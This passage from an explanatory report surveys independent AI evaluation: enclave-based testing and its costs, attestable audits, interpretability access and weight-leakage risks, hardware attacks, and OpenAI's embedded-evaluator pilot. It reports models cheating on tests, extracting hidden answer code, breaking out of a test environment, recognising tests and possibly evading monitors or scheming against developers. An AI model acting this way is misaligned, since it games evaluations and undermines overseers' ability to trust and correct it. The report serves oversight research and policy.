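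The 2024 trial was better in one respect, because its enclave ran on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft was neither the developer nor the evaluator. Google could do the same by running a future test on another company's cloud. It would then have to trust an enclave on a rival's servers with the model's weights, much as AVERI trusted one on Google's servers with its prompts. An easier improvement would be to stay on Google's cloud but have AVERI, or someone it chooses, verify the chips' signatures directly.

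### The cost in speed

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's overhead at less than 5% and cite Nvidia's article on the H100, but that figure isn't in the article. According to the article, the GPU computes at its normal speed, and the delay comes mainly from encrypting data sent between it and the main processor, which limits the connection to about 4 GB per second. Filling the H100's 80 GB of memory at that rate would take 20 seconds. After that, sending a few pages of text in each direction shouldn't add much delay, so a small overhead is plausible, but its size depends on the workload.

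The most relevant measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla, who used the same type of Google machine as the pilots. With a steady stream of requests, protection cut the output of a 7-billion-parameter model by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model by 17%. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive.

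Earlier studies of the H100 found smaller effects. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported losses of less than 7% for most requests and almost none for larger models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reported losses of 4% to 8%, which shrank when the chip handled more text at once.

Software setup may explain some of the difference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that Nvidia's newer B200 lost only 1% to 3% of its performance with a careful setup but 30% to 40% with standard software. Their company, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in showing that the overhead can be low, but the second result makes the technology look worse.

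An evaluator who can't tune the software should probably plan for a slowdown of more than 5%, but this is unlikely to decide whether a test goes ahead. A 17% loss of speed would add about 13 minutes to a one-hour test, while negotiating a contract and reviewing the code can take weeks.

### Larger models

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one H100, but the largest models don't. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 GB for its weights. That takes at least 13 H100s, not counting the memory needed to process prompts.

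Nvidia now offers a mode that protects eight H100s or H200s and the switches that connect them as a single enclave. According to *Announcing NVIDIA Secure AI General Availability*, this mode does not encrypt the links between the GPUs, to make them faster. Someone who physically tapped those links might be able to read the traffic. The B200 can encrypt it, but Asad and Grunseid found that the overhead rises with the share of time a model spends on this traffic. A model spread across several servers also needs encrypted connections between them, and each side has to check the attestation of every machine.

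Encrypting the traffic between GPUs doesn't hide its timing. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the pattern of messages could reveal something about how a model works, and that this risk grows with the number of GPUs. The risk affects the developer more than the evaluator and matters most if the enclave is on someone else's cloud.

The problem of unread code may also get worse with larger models. Google found it too difficult to remove proprietary code from the software for one of its smaller models, and developers have even more reason to write special software for models that run on dozens of chips. A reviewer whom both sides trust could read the code in private, build it and tell the evaluator which fingerprint to expect. The evaluator would then have to trust the reviewer, which is much better than trusting the developer, but every change to the code would require another review.

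Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. They want checking an enclave to be as simple as looking for the padlock in a web browser, an idea that came up during the 2024 trial. Standard test software would help, because a developer could approve it once and reuse it for each new model. But a padlock shows only that a connection is private, and many fraudulent websites have one. A similar symbol for evaluations could show that the enclave ran the approved software, but not whether anyone had reviewed that software carefully.

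A developer may also provide a version of its model without safeguards, and in a double-blind test the developer can't read the prompts to check for misuse. The approved code could cap the number of prompts and reject any that aren't on a fixed list. An independent reviewer could read the list beforehand and give the developer the list's fingerprint. The developer would then know that every prompt belonged to the agreed test. This wouldn't work for a human tester who writes each prompt in response to the model's last reply.

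Tests of hacking agents would be harder still, because the agent needs tools and target computers, and all of these would have to be inside the enclave or safely connected to it. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also help contain such a model. They suggest that if the model tried to change its weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop.

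This doesn't follow from how they describe attestation. The enclave fingerprints each layer of software as it loads, so a later change in memory wouldn't alter a report that the chip has already signed. That is why they warn against leaving remote login switched on. To catch an agent like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, the enclave would need a program that kept checking the software throughout the test and that the agent couldn't tamper with.

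## Proposals for public proof and for access to a model's internals

The Gemini pilots gave the public no way to check the results, and AVERI received only the model's replies, which may not show why it behaved as it did. Two proposals would use enclaves to address these limits. One would publish proof that a particular model took a particular test, and the other would let evaluators study a model's internals without receiving its weights.

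### A test result anyone can check

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, assume that the developer won't share its weights, that the auditor will share its test only with a regulator, and that neither side trusts the owner of the computers. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The procedure then has three steps:

1. If the enclave is too small for the full model, the developer makes a smaller version inside another enclave by storing each weight less precisely, which is called quantization. That enclave signs a statement linking the fingerprints of the two versions.
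2. The developer and the auditor send their encrypted material to a fresh enclave, which runs the test and releases a single overall result. It also signs a statement linking the result to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.
3. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in an enclave that compares its fingerprint with the log and shuts down if they don't match. The customer receives each reply with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

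The third step would stop a developer from submitting one model for testing and selling another. A customer who got a harmful reply could also show it to the regulator as proof that the test had missed something. But the developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves. Any change to the weights would also produce a new fingerprint, so someone would have to decide which changes need a full new test.

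The first step is weaker because it proves only that the small version came from the full model, not that the two behave alike. In a dangerous-capability test, the small version might fail at tasks the full model can do, which would give the developer an official record that makes its product look safer than it is.

The public also sees only the test's fingerprint, which is enough to confirm that two models took the same test but not to judge whether the test was any good. For example, signing a score on the original FrontierMath would not have made it correct.

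### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPUs, so the model ran on ordinary processors. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, with its weights cut to about four bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies. They then repeated the tests without an enclave, on two ordinary machines and on a GPU:

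| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Eight cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Nvidia L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

At the paper's prices, the prototype's enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and 2.2 times as much as four ordinary cores without an enclave. The paper reports that the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but that is the ratio for the four ordinary cores.

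Encryption accounts for little of this. The enclave was only about 10% slower than four unprotected cores, and it cost more mainly because it needed a larger machine, with some cores left outside the enclave. The lack of a GPU mattered far more. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 1,000-token reply would take nine minutes and a hacking agent's million-token transcript more than six days.

The lower accuracy doesn't seem to come from the enclave either. All three processor setups used the four-bit model, and with 500 questions, chance alone could explain the differences between them. The GPU ran the model at 16 bits per weight, which probably explains much of its lead. The software couldn't score about a tenth of the enclave's MMLU replies because of their format, and excluding those raises the enclave's accuracy to 57.4%.

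The enclave's XSum summaries were also less similar to the reference summaries than the GPU's, scoring 0.47 against 0.58. On ToxicChat, a classifier judged 2.4% of the enclave's replies toxic, against 2.6% of the GPU's, a difference of one reply in 500. None of these benchmarks tests a dangerous capability, where the loss of precision might matter more.

Schnabl and colleagues expected that an enclave with a GPU could cut the overhead to about five times the normal cost. Later measurements suggest that this estimate was too high, although the results vary widely. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an overhead of 35% to 63% in tokens per second on a single Nvidia H200, well above most figures for the H100. The overhead shrank with longer prompts and when the GPU handled more requests at once, so an evaluator can reduce it by sending questions in large batches.

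### Zero-knowledge proofs

Anyone relying on the prototype has to trust AWS, which both designed the enclave and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Someone would then have to break all of them to fake the result, although breaking any one would be enough to steal the weights or the questions.

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer. Whoever runs the model also computes a mathematical proof that a model with a specific fingerprint gave specific replies. Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing about the weights.

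The difficulty is that proofs are slow and expensive to make. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, says making one has historically taken many orders of magnitude more time than running the model. Researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere have been reducing that time over the past two years, and the summary describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. For now, an enclave is the more practical choice. If a proof multiplied the cost of running Llama on the GPU by 1,000, 100,000 tokens would cost $120. The multiple would have to fall below 48 for a proof to be cheaper than even the slow Nitro prototype.

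A zero-knowledge proof also doesn't solve the mutual privacy problem. It hides secrets from the people who check the proof, but the computer that makes the proof has to read both the weights and the questions. If that computer belongs to the developer, the developer sees the test. The method therefore suits a developer that wants to prove its secret model's score on a public benchmark.

Other kinds of cryptography can hide both. In secure multi-party computation, several computers work on scrambled pieces of the data, and none of them can read the whole. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token reply would take about 25 hours, while the Nitro prototype would need less than three minutes with a model of similar size.

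A simpler way to check which model gave a reply is to run the same prompt again and compare the replies. The checker still needs access to the weights, but only has to rerun a sample of prompts. A model can give different replies to the same prompt even with the usual randomness switched off, partly because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Researchers at the workshop presented a prototype that handles this variation. Anthropic has also promised to build a prototype that signs a model's outputs, so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights.

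### Looking inside the model

Proving that a model took a test doesn't help much if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need access to the model's internals because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. One technique is steering, which changes the model's activations while it runs. If weakening the signals associated with being tested makes the model behave worse, its original good behaviour was probably not a reliable guide to how it behaves outside tests. Testers have used steering on Claude Mythos Preview.

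*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper, proposes a "de facto glass-box" system. The model runs in an enclave, and the evaluator's code reaches it through an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard set of functions that return internal signals but not the weights. Anything the evaluator takes out must pass through a controlled exit, which limits how much of the model someone could reconstruct from it.

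Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has published a design with much the same parts. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list four things its interface would let an evaluator do:

- copy activations from chosen layers while the model handles a prompt;
- steer the model by changing those activations;
- see which "experts" handle each token, in models that send each token through only some of their sub-networks;
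- calculate input gradients, which show how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output.

An evaluator might use the last of these to find out whether a model refused a request because of the request itself or because a phrase made the prompt look like a test.

Pour Demain has tested part of this by running GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200s inside an enclave. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies activations. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave platform, protection added 33.4% to the running time with vllm-lens and 6.7% without it. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) reports the second result as 5–7%, which is fair for ordinary questions but too low for tests that copy activations.

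The difference comes from how the processor gives the GPU its instructions. Producing one token takes hundreds of operations. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command. The hooks that vllm-lens uses to copy activations don't run during a replay, so the software has to send each operation separately. The encrypted connection between the processor and the GPU adds overhead to each one. Asad and Grunseid also found a fixed overhead for each operation on Nvidia's newer B200.

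The 33.4% figure compares vllm-lens inside an enclave with vllm-lens outside one, so it leaves out the tool's own slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings that seem to come from a different model. A run took 0.445 seconds with ordinary software and no enclave, 1.567 seconds (about 3.5 times as long) with vllm-lens and no enclave, and 2.168 seconds (nearly five times as long) with both. Much of this slowdown may be avoidable, because the software could send separate instructions only for the layers under study and replay the rest.

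Even a fivefold slowdown would be acceptable for many tests. Model size is a harder limit, because eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, and the workshop summary says the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes.

Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but it used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, so nobody had a reason to attack the controls. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* acknowledges that its interface still needs to be built and tested, although it considers the underlying enclave technology ready for use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. OpenMined and Pour Demain have proposed a European pilot.

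### How signals can give away weights

Suppose one layer of a model turns 8,000 numbers into another 8,000 by multiplying them by a table of weights:

y = Wx,

where x is the list of numbers going in, y is the list coming out, and W is the table. W contains 8,000 × 8,000, or 64 million, weights.

An evaluator who sees x and y for one token gets 8,000 equations, one for each number in y. After 8,000 tokens, or about a dozen pages of text, the evaluator has 64 million equations for 64 million unknown weights. With the inputs side by side in a table X and the outputs in a table Y, the solution is

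W = YX⁻¹.

This works if no input is a combination of the others. In practice, it would take more tokens because values are rounded and some inputs resemble each other. Models also have other steps between these multiplications, so the task is much harder for someone who sees activations at only a few points. Still, the example shows that a modest amount of raw data can be enough to copy a layer.

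Output probabilities can leak information in a similar way. A language model usually ends by multiplying its last activations, say 8,000 numbers, by a table that gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each prompt produces a list of 100,000 scores, but every list is a combination of the same 8,000 columns in the table. An attacker who collects complete lists will find that, after about 8,000 of them, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals the width of the layer and the table itself, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

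Log-probabilities differ from the scores only by a constant for each prompt, so they reveal almost as much. An API that shows only the few most likely tokens slows the attack. Attestable Audits has this weakness too. Its design doesn't stop customers from extracting information about the model through their prompts, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge.

A strict limit on the amount of data leaving the enclave helps against all of these attacks. A file of B bits can have at most 2^B different contents, so it can't distinguish between more than 2^B possible models, no matter what code wrote it. In the example, the inputs and outputs for 8,000 tokens take up 256 MB at two bytes per number, and the table of weights takes up 128 MB. An evaluator who could take out only 1 MB would have room for less than 1% of the table.

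The limit has to cover the total that all evaluators take out over time. Otherwise, 128 cooperating evaluators could each take out 1 MB and reassemble the table. For the same reason, the US research data centers track every result a project has released.

A size limit doesn't protect small secrets, such as the width of the layer, which fits in two bytes. A developer might also consider a short description of its model's architecture more sensitive than a megabyte of assorted weights. Someone therefore has to check the files' contents as well as their size. The safest arrangement is to analyse the activations inside the enclave and release only the conclusions.

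### Which audits need this access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much internal access improves an audit. They trained probes to answer three audit questions while varying the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the probe. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only the model's output. The next level added its scores or probabilities, and further levels added hidden layers one at a time, from the last to the first.

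| Audit question | Models | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does a classifier treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer report the real answer, or the answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Internal access, especially to early layers |
| Is the model lying? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The hidden layer nearest the output |

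For a fairness audit, an evaluator may do better to ask for more API queries than for internal access. Goyal and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors could negotiate similar trades in other audits, exchanging access for data and computing power. How much data or computing power makes up for less access will depend on the question, and results from small classifiers may not carry over to frontier models.

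Internal access was most useful for catching a developer that swaps answers, but an enclave may make that access unnecessary. If approved software sends the prompt to the model and encrypts the reply for the evaluator, the developer cannot substitute another reply. The evaluator would still have to check that the reply came from the right model, as Attestable Audits does with fingerprints.

The case for internal access is stronger for lie detection, though it may not take much access. Adding layers further from the output helped little. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies that weren't in the training data, more access didn't always help, but a larger probe did. The earlier research they cite is also mixed. In one exercise, a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access didn't. In another study, detectors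 that used internal signals were only slightly better than those that didn't.

A developer might therefore agree to show an evaluator just the last hidden layer. This is still risky, because an evaluator who took away both that layer's activations (x in the earlier equation) and the token scores (y) could solve for the final table of weights exactly. The evaluator can instead run the probe inside the enclave and take away only its yes-or-no verdicts, which would fit in 375 bytes for 3,000 replies. The largest probe in the lie-detection experiments had 30,000 parameters, or 120 KB at four bytes each, so the evaluator could also take the probe away under a 1 MB limit if the developer allowed it.

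Goyal and colleagues didn't test some of the questions that most interest safety evaluators, such as whether a model is hiding an ability or whether its developer has really removed dangerous knowledge. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* gives these as reasons for deeper access. They seem like good reasons, because a model hiding an ability will by definition give misleading replies. But it would be useful to run the same kind of experiment on these questions before asking developers to give access to more layers.

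### Attacks on the hardware

Limiting what leaves an enclave doesn't protect the data if someone can read the enclave's memory directly. Researchers have published several physical attacks since 2025. BadRAM, which Schnabl and colleagues cite, uses a memory module that misreports its own size. Two addresses then lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker bypass the processor's protections. In other attacks, researchers put a small device on the connection between the processor and its memory, then recorded or replayed the encrypted data. Some of these attacks recovered the keys that chips use to sign attestations.

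A stolen signing key could defeat both proposals. Its holder could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave and receive the evaluator's questions or the developer's weights. The holder could also sign invented test results for the public log, at least until the manufacturer revoked the key.

AMD responded to BadRAM with a firmware update. Intel and AMD have generally replied to attacks on the memory connection by saying that their products aren't meant to stop someone with this kind of physical access, and that customers should rely on the data centre's security. That answer is reasonable for a company worried about a remote hacker, but not for an evaluator in AVERI's position, whose test questions are in the developer's own data centre.

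The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is unsure whether the security assumptions are acceptable for governing AI. The answer probably depends on what the enclave protects. An imperfect enclave may be good enough for a few hundred replaceable questions, but a developer has good reason to want stronger protection for a frontier model's weights.

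Physical security can make up some of the difference. The workshop summary recommends enclosures that prevent tampering, or at least detect and record it. An evaluator and a developer could put a sealed machine in a data centre that neither owns, and both could inspect it before and after the test. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes three ways to arrange the system that place different amounts of trust in different parties.

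These measures may not be enough against a government that controls the building. For that case, the summary suggests adding instruments outside the computers, such as sensors that record power use. These instruments reveal few secrets because they give only a rough picture of what the chips are doing, and they don't depend on a signature from a chip that the government may have compromised.

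## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI

A developer can avoid much of this engineering by letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access close to an employee's. They can examine training records, internal test results and monitoring systems, which tests through an API or an enclave normally don't cover. The developer protects its secrets through contracts and by approving the evaluators, supplying their computers and reviewing what they publish.

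### From the September promises to the November pilot

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development and said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems.

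Neither company had worked out the details. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. AVERI had, however, proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). There is also no settled way to pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is a consulting firm that also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest in models reaching the market.

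OpenAI's principles, published on September 22, rely on two definitions, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence, along with its assumptions and limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks. OpenAI wants evaluators to check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. The principles also give developers time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, and let developers request redactions.

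On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table's information on Transluce comes from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its information on the other three comes from OpenAI's text as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator | What it will study | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions), including unreleased ones; relevant training data; test results; monitoring systems and what they flagged |
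| Goodfire | Training runs, to help monitor and debug them | Models' internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A few models, including at least one for internal use only, with their written reasoning; selected tests; many old transcripts; safety-case documents |

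Goodfire's role differs from the others' because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

The pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz seems right that the pilot is welcome, with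 credible evaluators and useful questions, but doesn't meet the pledge.

### On OpenAI's computers

A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff will spend six weeks there from early December. OpenAI provides their devices, workspace and computing power, and must approve each person, which lets it screen for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce is not taking payment.

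Transluce's announcement doesn't say what its staff may copy from those devices. OpenAI can presumably stop them from taking files away, as the US research data centers do with thin clients. This protects OpenAI, but an evaluator who leaves without the evidence can't recheck it if somebody disputes the report. OpenAI could agree to keep the relevant transcripts for a fixed period, as the US centers do with a project's files for two years.

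Using OpenAI's computers also puts the evaluator's secrets at risk. Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on the models, and whoever manages the computers may be able to read them. An embedded evaluator should therefore avoid bringing a secret test it hopes to reuse. Much of the planned work doesn't need one, because Transluce is reviewing tests that OpenAI wrote and METR is studying a training run that OpenAI chose. Most of the secrets then belong to OpenAI, which removes much of the mutual privacy problem.

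Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen run and the agreed access.

Apollo may speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If another employee approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But under this rule, an employee can't raise a concern with Apollo privately. Von Arx argues that interviewing employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots".

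Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap. If it can't see those records and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule helps keep Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI block any claim that rests only on people's memories.

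### What OpenAI can keep out of a report

OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it much more control. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes contract excerpts that required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. Results from an unreleased model were confidential, including the evaluator's own work. Confidentiality depended on whether the model was public on the planned publication date, so an evaluator could sometimes wait for the release. Waiting wouldn't help with a helpful-only version, which the public never gets. One excerpt also made the terms of the contract confidential.

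METR (2026) reports that its post on the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications teams. The two sides had an informal understanding that this review would cover only confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

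The published post was unflattering to OpenAI. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The cheating made it hard to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The post's publication is good evidence that OpenAI doesn't block every embarrassing finding, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI blocks one, because outsiders can't see unpublished posts.

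The November terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the report. Both can describe the conditions they worked under, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will do this using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

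OpenAI can still ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". An embedded evaluator is there to study non-public information, so this wording could cover almost everything it learns. The safeguard against overuse is that Transluce can embarrass OpenAI by complaining publicly, though it might struggle to explain the problem without revealing what OpenAI removed.

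Statistics agencies use a much narrower test. They check whether an accredited researcher's results reveal confidential information, not whether the agency likes the conclusion. If they could block anything based on non-public records, they could block every result. Apollo's terms are closer to this approach because they rule out one bad reason for a redaction. It would be even better to list the acceptable reasons, such as withholding details that would help someone copy the model or defeat its safeguards, and to mark each redaction with its reason.

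Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that a model like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face breach was trying to escape its test environment, Transluce could tell OpenAI but not the public. OpenAI published its own account of the breach and let Wijk and colleagues publish theirs. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach, so OpenAI was under pressure to explain it.

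Transluce will give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee can compare the public version with the original. The committee also hears disputes about access and redactions. Transluce describes it as independent, and its members may well be willing to overrule the company's managers, but it is still part of OpenAI's own governance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, thinks the most important condition of OpenAI's restructuring is that directors consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. A director could cite that duty to argue for publishing a worrying result, or for withholding one that might help an attacker.

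Critics fear that confidentiality will give developers control over evaluators' findings, while developers worry about losing trade secrets or helping attackers. METR, whose own reports have gone through developer review, thinks it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for sensitive technical details. The dispute is mainly about who makes the final decision on what a report can include. An independent reviewer could check for trade secrets without changing the conclusions, but OpenAI would then have to trust that reviewer with the secrets.

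### The October dismissals

Between the September promises and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*). The Wall Street Journal's sources claimed that the researchers had shared it with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The researchers say that working with outside evaluators was part of their jobs.

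These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Someone whose job involves talking to evaluators can still tell them more than the company has approved. The rules may also have been unclear, or OpenAI may have applied them more strictly than before. Outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and what permission they had. Describing a failed safety test to an evaluator who had already signed a confidentiality agreement would be very different from sending the details of a training method to someone who hadn't.

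OpenAI has a legitimate reason to enforce such rules. Attackers can steal data held by an outside organisation, however good its intentions, as they did at Mercor. A statistics agency would also take action against an employee who gave a researcher confidential records without approval, even for a worthwhile study.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, sees the dismissals as evidence of the danger of relying on AI companies to regulate themselves. Koch works to help AI whistleblowers speak out and writes from that perspective. Whatever the three researchers did, their dismissal could discourage others from speaking to evaluators. Employees who aren't sure what is allowed have little to gain from speaking frankly and might lose their jobs over it.

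The approved list in the November terms may help with this. It restricts who can talk, but it also gives the people on it some assurance that OpenAI wants them to talk. Written rules on which subjects they can discuss would help more. Employees also need a way to report a serious concern without asking the managers it involves.

### What early access can catch

The best argument for accepting these restrictions is that an evaluator outside the company may miss the most serious risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons not to rely on tests of the final model shortly before its release:

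- A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the model could do harm there, for example by interfering with the training of its successor.
- Some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.
- A model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Apollo says that tests of a final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident. That is convincing for the unreleased research model, which an outside evaluator would probably never have received, but less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. In June, less than three weeks before Hugging Face cut off the intruders, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code containing an expected answer and had used exploits to learn about a hidden set of tests. METR had found the model's habit of going after the answers,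 though it hadn't predicted a break-in at another company. METR couldn't assess through an API whether OpenAI's test environment would contain a model that did this.

METR agrees that this kind of question needs deeper access. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. If a later model seemed better behaved, METR says, ordinary tests before release couldn't show whether it had improved or had only learned to evade the monitors.

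Evaluators with early access still need to test the final version. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said its own testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks, and the public had to rely on that claim. An evaluator who had spent months studying earlier checkpoints would have had the same problem, because safeguards can change just before release.

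Nor does access guarantee a useful result, a concern that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) puts in its title. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong tests find no tendency to do so.
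3. The model has never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about it, the developer would notice.

The third claim is easy to disprove, since one clear attempt is enough, but very hard to confirm. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 10,000 transcripts. An evaluator who carefully reads 1,000 transcripts chosen at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt:

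1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095.

The evaluator would need about 30,000 transcripts for a 95% chance. Like Wijk and colleagues, Apollo's team would need AI models to search that many, and would have to allow for the models' mistakes. If OpenAI chose the transcripts, the evaluators might learn little about the rest, even from 30,000 clean ones. A report should therefore state how many transcripts the evaluators examined, how many existed and who selected them.

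Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Of these three requirements, influence is the hardest to write into a contract.

### How companies respond to findings

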